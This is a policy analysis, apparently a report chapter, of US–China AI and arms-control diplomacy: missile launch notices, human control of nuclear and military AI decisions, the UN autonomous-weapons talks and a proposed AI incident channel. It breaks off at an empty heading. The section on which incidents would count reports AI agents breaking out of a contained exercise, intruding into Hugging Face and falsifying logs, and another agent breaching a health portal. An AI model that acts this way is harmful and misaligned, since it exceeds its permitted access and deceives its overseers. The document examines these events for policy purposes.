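For the first minutes after lift-off, a missile test and a real attack look much the same to an early-warning satellite. Under a US–Soviet agreement of 31 May 1988, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launched from land or a submarine. The notices go through the risk reduction centres (Russian Life, 2009). China and Russia signed their own launch notification agreement in 2009. Britain and France give notice under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement with about 140 participants.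 Russia also belongs to it, but China does not, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026).

China has instead decided case by case whether to warn other countries of missile tests. It gave warning before its September 2024 test and again on 6 July 2026, when a nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. In 2026 it warned Japan, which it had not told in 2024, along with Australia, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea. But New Zealand said the launch came only two hours after the warning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026). An American official said China gave Washington a few hours' notice and too little detail, well short of what the other four P5 members provide. Mao Ning, speaking for China's foreign ministry,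 called the complaint "typical double standards" because American submarines test missiles every year (AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026)).

Two hours' notice is enough for the most important purpose, which is to make a government unlikely to mistake a test for an attack during the roughly half an hour a missile takes to cross the Pacific. It is much less useful to a fishing crew near the impact area. China also left observers guessing about which missile it had fired. Taiwan identified it as a JL-2, while a Chinese expert thought it was probably the newer JL-3, which can reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters.

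In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, with each notice stating the class of missile, launch window, launch area and planned trajectory. The group said such notices "do not constrain any nation's military development" (Gokce 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that giving notice was a gesture of goodwill by Beijing, which others should not exploit for geopolitical ends.

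Launch notices involve a small version of the transparency–security trade-off. A full day's warning gives a rival time to move ships and aircraft into position to record the missile's radio signals and the warhead's re-entry, and so to learn how well both work. Washington and Moscow have accepted this risk since 1988. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reported that a maritime intelligence company had already published images of two Chinese tracking ships in the Pacific, so the test would have been hard to keep secret anyway.

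ECFR considers a launch notification agreement between the United States, Russia and China one of the more feasible next steps. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, so only the United States and China lack one with each other. ECFR suggests that China could handle the messages by opening its own risk reduction centre, which could also be used in a crisis. China's agreement with Russia shows that it is willing to share launch dates with a foreign government. It seems to object to being obliged to share them with the United States, and it has so far rejected calls for new agreements. A duty to give regular notice would still be an easier request than a limit on warheads, since China already gives some of the information.

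### Xi's proposal in Shenzhen

At the three-way summit of 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump and Putin that without communication "minor frictions could escalate into major conflicts". He proposed regular high-level exchanges, open channels at all levels, and mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention among the three countries (TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges*). The text of the leaders' declaration published by Global Times does not mention a crisis mechanism.

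Xi did not say who would run the mechanism, what would trigger it or whether the three militaries would take part. He presented it alongside principles for relations among the three countries, including mutual respect and non-interference, and said that they should consult before acting on major sensitive issues, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Taiwan is the most sensitive issue for Beijing, so Washington could suspect that the mechanism would require it to give advance warning of arms sales to Taiwan. It may also see little use in including Moscow on calls during a Taiwan crisis, when a Russian official could pass on what he heard to Beijing's commanders.

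A three-way mechanism makes more sense for problems that inherently involve all three countries. If an early-warning system reported a missile over the north Pacific, each government would want to know quickly whether either of the others had fired it, and three linked centres could tell them in minutes. The proposal at least puts China on record in favour of crisis channels with the United States, which will make it a little more awkward for Beijing to close them again.

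### Unofficial talks on AI

When officials are not talking, or cannot yet say what they want, experts sometimes meet in their place. In Track II talks the participants have no official role, while Track 1.5 talks also include officials who attend in a private capacity. What participants say does not bind their governments, so they can try out ideas that a diplomat would need permission to mention. At the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War precedent for such talks, American scientists argued in the 1960s that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed that argument in 1967, but five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Historians who credit Pugwash with helping to change Soviet policy point to Soviet scientists who took the argument home to their leaders.

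The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In a 2020 article in *Noema* magazine, they described discussions of which targets AI-enabled weapons should never strike, how much human control such weapons need and what international rules might look like. The participants have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The work is slow, but negotiators on AI would otherwise lack the kind of agreed definitions that New START's negotiators could draw on from decades of earlier talks.

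The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve more scientists than security experts. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan. At the first meeting, in Britain in October 2023, participants called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" for AI systems. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, help people to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. It also should not be able to mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

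In Venice that September, the participants proposed agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, a requirement that developers demonstrate the safety of powerful models, and research into ways for governments to verify each other's claims. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 again called for red lines that other countries could verify. These statements are more specific than anything Washington and Beijing have signed on the subject. But the signatories could agree more easily than governments, because the organisers had invited people already worried about the risks and none of them had to give up a model or a data centre.

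The talks have links to governments. Xue chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, and Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. Chinese professors also take a greater political risk than American ones when they sign public statements with foreigners on a strategic technology, so their signatures suggest that Beijing at least tolerates the ideas. American signatures are little evidence of the White House's views.

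It is harder to show that the talks changed a government's policy. Participants in unofficial talks had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the United States had adopted that position on its own in 2022, so the talks can't explain why it agreed. They may have helped persuade Beijing, though no Chinese official has said so publicly.

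## Human control of weapons: two US–China statements and the UN talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government published the same commitment. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not say what that would require.

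In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", and Britain and France made a similar promise that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to follow, and that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. They announced no agreement, but the two countries' leaders announced one six months later. Neither gave up much by agreeing. There was no public evidence that China planned to let software launch its missiles, and the Communist Party guards its control of the nuclear forces too closely to want to hand it to a machine.

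### What a human decision leaves to software

The American promise of 2022 covered all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, whereas Biden and Xi's Lima sentence mentioned only the decision itself. Under the Lima wording, software could interpret radar and satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response. A person would still make the decision, but would base it on what the software reported. Once a leader had given the order, software could also choose the targets and assign missiles to them.

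This matters most in early warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as the exhaust of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. An AI system that merged satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one estimate would leave an officer with less separate evidence to check that estimate against.

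Greater accuracy would not remove the problem, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 launches and other heat sources a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack. It will raise a false alarm about once a decade. If a real attack comes once a century, ten in eleven alarms will be false. Yet a leader with ten minutes to respond may find it hard to disbelieve a system that is right 99.99% of the time. If China is preparing to launch its silo-based missiles on warning, as American intelligence claims, its leaders could one day have to decide just as quickly whether to believe an alarm.

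### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Donald Trump and Xi took up the subject two years later, on 19 November 2026, when they met in Shenzhen before the three-way summit with Vladimir Putin. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on CNBC, using the Trump administration's name for AI, "SI" (for "super intelligence"). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

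Bessent's phrases describe different rules. A general might order an air campaign in which software picks and strikes 1,000 targets without human approval. If a person has to take part in any military decision, the general would break the rule 1,000 times. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, he would comply with it. If it covers major actions, his compliance depends on whether a single air strike counts as major, which nobody has said. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice or be monitored.

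According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In China's account of the meeting, which Global Times (2026) took from the official news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention weapons or military decisions. Xi may have agreed to a military rule and left it out of the public version, or Bessent may have read a military meaning into a general remark.

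American delegates at the UN talks in Geneva that week said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November. All of this evidence comes from the American side. Bessent is well placed to know what the leaders said, because he is the lead American official on relations with China, as Mint notes, but he does not run the armed forces that would have to obey the rule.

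The Lima sentence is therefore firmer than Bessent's version, although it covers much less. Both governments published it, so each can hold the other to the same words. Beijing could disown Bessent's version without contradicting anything it has said in public.

### Why nobody can count human decisions

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not an officer's approval of a strike. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for that approval or attacks without it, and the drone's crew could change the setting in minutes. An inspector who read the code would learn only how the weapon worked on the day of the visit, but would also learn how it recognises targets, and so how to fool it. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their dead zone because of this difficulty.

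Even an honest account of procedure may not show whether a person was really in control. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of its war there. One officer approving 1,000 targets around the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Ten officers working in parallel would have a little over 14 minutes. A person would approve every strike in both cases, but only the ten officers would have much time to check whether a building is a barracks or a school.

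In Coe and Vaynman's model, an uncheckable pledge is one where τ, the chance of detecting an attempt to cheat, is zero. The condition for keeping the bargain then reduces to

*G* ≤ *S* + *k*/(δλ)

With the same invented values as before, the bargain holds only if *G*, the gain from cheating, is at most about 15. The earlier examples used 25 and 50.

The nuclear pledge is more believable than the wider one, partly because a leader gains little by letting a computer start a nuclear war without him, except perhaps the assurance of retaliation if an enemy kills him first. Autonomy offers a large advantage on the battlefield. A drone that doesn't need approval can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and can react faster than one that waits for an operator. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their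 adversaries. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026.

Both governments could still make their promises more informative, starting by publishing doctrine. A Pentagon directive last revised in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation, but American officers must follow the directive and outsiders can quote it. China has published position papers on military AI but no comparable set of rules for its own forces.

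They could also describe the steps between a warning and a launch order. Without revealing codes, locations or names, each country could say how many people must agree, which of them see the raw data as well as the software's conclusion, and what happens if they disagree. A joint exercise could then test the procedure with a false alarm, perhaps modelled on the one in 1983, while officers from the other country observe whether anyone questions the software.

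Shared definitions would be the easiest to produce. "Major military action" could mean, for example, any attack on another state's territory or on a crewed ship. Liao agrees that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendation. With clear limits, Chinese officers would know what their government had promised, and neither side could claim that the rule did not apply if an autonomous weapon sank a crewed ship. Washington still could not see what happened inside a Chinese command post in wartime.

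### The UN talks and the consensus rule

A much larger group of countries has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these as weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a remote operator chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

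The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, including China, Russia and the United States. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) says that any agreement is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator. One advantage of the consensus rule for arms control is that no major military power can complain that others outvoted it.

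In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Leaving the nature of the instrument open let countries that wanted a treaty work on the same text as countries that wanted voluntary guidelines, but it postponed their main disagreement until the end of 2026.

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier treaty that would ban the worst autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting where they operate, for how long, and against what kinds of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. China also accepts two tiers, but has a very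 different view of which weapons belong in each.

### Testing China's list on one drone

In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and said that countries should ban the unacceptable ones. It gave five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. A hypothetical drone helps explain them. An army releases the drone over a town to look for people carrying rifles. It carries an explosive charge, has no radio link that an enemy could jam, and attacks anyone whose image matches its stored pattern. Its software does not change after launch.

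| China's characteristic | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: a charge and other means sufficient to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, once it is in the air |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect: it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only people who seem to have rifles |
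| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

The drone has three of the five characteristics, so the ban would not cover it if a weapon must have all five, which is the natural reading. If any one were enough, China's proposal would ban rifles, because they are lethal. The paper says that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons are not limited to these five, but adding more required characteristics would make the category even smaller.

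Yet the ICRC's proposal would ban the drone because it targets people. The drone might kill a police officer, a farmer with a shotgun or a soldier trying to surrender.

Hardly any real weapon would have all five characteristics. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on only those indiscriminate weapons that also have the other four characteristics adds little. Few commanders would want a weapon that could not be stopped and that developed abilities they had not expected. A manufacturer could also avoid the ban by fitting a stop command, even one that would not work through jamming.

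The list of what makes a weapon unacceptable is only half of China's position. China also says that an acceptable weapon must always be under human control, that people must be able to suspend it at any time, and that it must comply with humanitarian law. The hypothetical drone does not meet these conditions either, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable, and the paper does not say what should happen to weapons in between. Since China wants to ban only the unacceptable ones, in practice this would leave most autonomous weapons to each government's judgement.

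### A common text in September, a delay in November

The experts spent 2025 arguing over definitions. Some governments wanted to cover only "lethal" systems, which would have left other autonomous weapons unregulated. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for decades. The United States was confident that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

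The group held its last two meetings in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and agreed a report on the final day. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to his summary, the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that humanitarian law applies to such weapons. It requires enough human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and sets out how people should exercise them. It also lists precautions for each stage of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

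China, Russia and the United States all allowed this text to pass, so they now have a common description of the weapons that two of them could use in a bilateral definition. But the group made concessions to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but said in the same speech that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage.

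According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and 66 of them were parties to the convention. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations at the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding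 and non-binding parts.

At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, and the experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not say that the instrument will be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol, a path that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but Russia or the United States can still block a treaty in 2028.

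According to the Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This fits its 2018 call for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. China also risked little by taking this position. It could appear more willing than Washington or Moscow while their objections made negotiations unlikely, and its own definition would keep any ban narrow if negotiations did start. Its real view would become clearer if Russia and the United States dropped their opposition and China had to comment on a draft that banned weapons like the drone above.

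Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could then veto the text. But China, Russia and the United States have not joined either of those treaties, and they could stay out of this one too.

### How the three powers voted

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, so governments have to take a position, although the resolutions do not bind them. The summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, produce voluntary texts that each government chooses whether to endorse. The first three numbers in brackets below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

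| Occasion | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly committee, 2023 (164–5–8) | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, 2025 (164–6–7) | Abstained | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, General Assembly, 2025 (118–9–44) | Did not oppose | Against | Against |
| AI in the military domain, General Assembly, 2025 (167–5–5) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Against |
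| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2023 committee vote comes from an earlier UN summary. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) confirms the total for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The summaries list the countries that voted no and, for most resolutions, those that abstained. A country on neither list either voted yes or did not vote. For the resolution on nuclear command, the summary lists only the nine countries that voted no, so China may have voted yes, abstained or not voted.

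American policy changed the most. In 2024 the United States supported the resolution on AI in the military domain, but in 2025 it opposed the new version, which mainly arranged informal discussions in Geneva. The Trump administration openly rejected a role for the UN. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US objection that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology.

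Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution on nuclear command, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution went further than the Lima sentence. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it demanded human control and oversight of whole "command, control and communications systems". Those would include early warning and the software that passes on orders. A government could oppose that demand and still intend to keep the final decision in human hands. China did not oppose it, but that is equally weak evidence of what China will do with its own systems.

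Support from other countries for rules on autonomous weapons has stayed high. In October 2026 the General Assembly's committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, which the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument. But China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have moved away from even voluntary texts. Both were among the about 60 countries that endorsed the first REAIM declaration in 2023. China declined to endorse the 2024 document in Seoul, two months before Xi accepted the narrower sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not. That declaration provided for no inspectors or penalties, so fear of exposing military secrets can't be the main reason either country refused.

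## The US–China dialogue on AI and its incident channel

The United States and China both declined to sign the A Coruña declaration on military AI in 2026, but that year they also held official talks on the risks of AI in general, their first since a single meeting in 2024. The most practical result so far is an agreement to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November, they had not said publicly what would count as an incident or who would receive the warnings.

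### A false start in Geneva

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, that government experts should meet. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, both technology specialists, led the American one. China also sent people from four government bodies that deal with science, economic planning, industry and the internet, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

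The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) called it "in-depth, professional and constructive". The talks then stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the make-up of the delegations and recommend that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts.

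Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as Bessent had already said (The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped to move AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, was more cautious and called the promise of the new channels "uncertain" in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

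Neither side trusted the other's reasons for talking. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. Asia Times also expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to be near the top of the agenda.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries" for incidents that affect national security, and that he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that he called the new forum the "US-China AI dialogue".

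China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Beijing had described the Geneva talks in nearly the same words, so it evidently did not regard the new talks as a continuation of them. The new talks also belong to a different forum. The commerce ministry later explained that He and Bessent lead them as part of the consultations in which they negotiate tariffs.

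One advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent can reach their leaders directly. Their teams also meet often. By September they had met eight times since the start of 2025, whereas the Geneva talks stopped after one meeting. Disputes over Taiwan, which have repeatedly interrupted military contacts, may do less harm to a forum run by economic officials, though disputes over trade could do more. The dialogue also has no obvious place for the engineers and security officials who would have to deal with an incident.

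Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking. That morning, he had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

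The two governments published separate lists of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
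| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |
| Military crisis memorandum | Not on the list | The two militaries will conclude one as soon as possible |

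The US and Chinese texts on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, except that the US text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI". This suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Trump himself preferred "SI", and even Bessent had not used it when he named the dialogue five days earlier. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using "AI".

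The difference in names would matter only if a government wanted an excuse not to report an incident. Most people use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to keep quiet about a breach by an ordinary model could claim that no "SI incident" had occurred. An agreed definition of an incident would remove that excuse, but neither text has one.

### From Bessent's speech to the "joint guardrails"

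Bessent gave the fullest description of the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel to warn of serious incidents, but told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On other occasions, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

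No further details of the channel became public that autumn. On 26 September Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that this was still unspecified, and that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

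Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The meeting produced the understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported and, according to China's readout, a promise of more cooperation on AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that day that regulation could hold back innovation with Xi's call for AI to stay under human control.

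The next day, at the White House, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. These remarks are evidence that Trump had become more willing to discuss rules, but not yet of an agreement, because nobody has described guardrails that either government could comply with.

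Taiwan's United Daily News reported shortly after the Shenzhen summit that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November for the next session of the working-level dialogue, and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants.

### Which incidents would count

The main precedent is an intrusion in July 2026. During an exercise that was meant to be contained, nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers use to share AI models. VOA reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

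Experts and officials have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Bessent has spoken of national security incidents. Each threshold gives different results when applied to the same events:

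| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Threat to national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Notice | Probably no notice | Arguable |
| Australian health portal | No notice: a third country | Depends on what the agent did with the data | Arguable |
| Imagined: an American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital | Notice | Notice | Probably notice |

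Triolo's threshold would produce the most messages, perhaps more than officials would have time to read, but the sender can apply it without the victim's help. A developer can tell from its own records that its agent entered a foreign network, but not whether a patient died as a result. A threshold based on harm would make the sender wait for information that only the victim has.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that has ordered an attack will not announce it. A criminal attack falls in between, since the state where the attacker lives may know nothing about it. Sisson thinks word of incidents that affect nuclear command systems or equally critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

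The Hugging Face case also shows how late a notice might come. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and press coverage. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known about the break-in for days before Washington was able to explain it. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of an incident would have been impossible to obey. The period would have to start when a developer suspects its own system. The victim's government would also have to be able to use the channel to ask whether an unexplained attack came from the other country's developers.

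Victims may also need help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A notice that included a way to stop the agent would have helped them more than an explanation.

### What the channel needs

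Each government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel depends first on domestic reporting. Triolo says both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A voluntary promise to report is least reliable for the incidents that would embarrass a company most. A company whose own product carried out an intrusion has reasons to stay silent, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, and it may prefer to investigate for a week before telling anyone.

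Each country also needs one office responsible for sending and receiving alerts. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock, offer a better model than Bessent's department or He's office, neither of which is an obvious place to analyse hostile code at any hour.

The receiving office must be able to confirm that an alert is genuine. An AI system that can break into a hospital's computers might also be able to forge an email from a ministry, and a false alert could persuade a victim to shut down equipment that was working normally. A dedicated line, codes agreed in advance and regular test messages would reduce this danger. The two offices also need a deadline for acknowledging an alert, perhaps 15 minutes, after which the sender would try another route.

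The hardest requirement is protecting sensitive details, and Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on it. Suppose an American AI agent gets into a Chinese hospital's network through an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals also use. If Washington describes the flaw so that the Chinese hospital can fix it, Chinese intelligence learns a way into any American hospital that has not yet fixed it. If Washington does not describe the flaw, the agent or another intruder may get in the same way. One solution would be to immediately send the address of the affected network, the time of entry and a way to stop the agent, and to describe the flaw only when the software's maker has a fix ready. Washington would not need to disclose how the developer built or trained the model.

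### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

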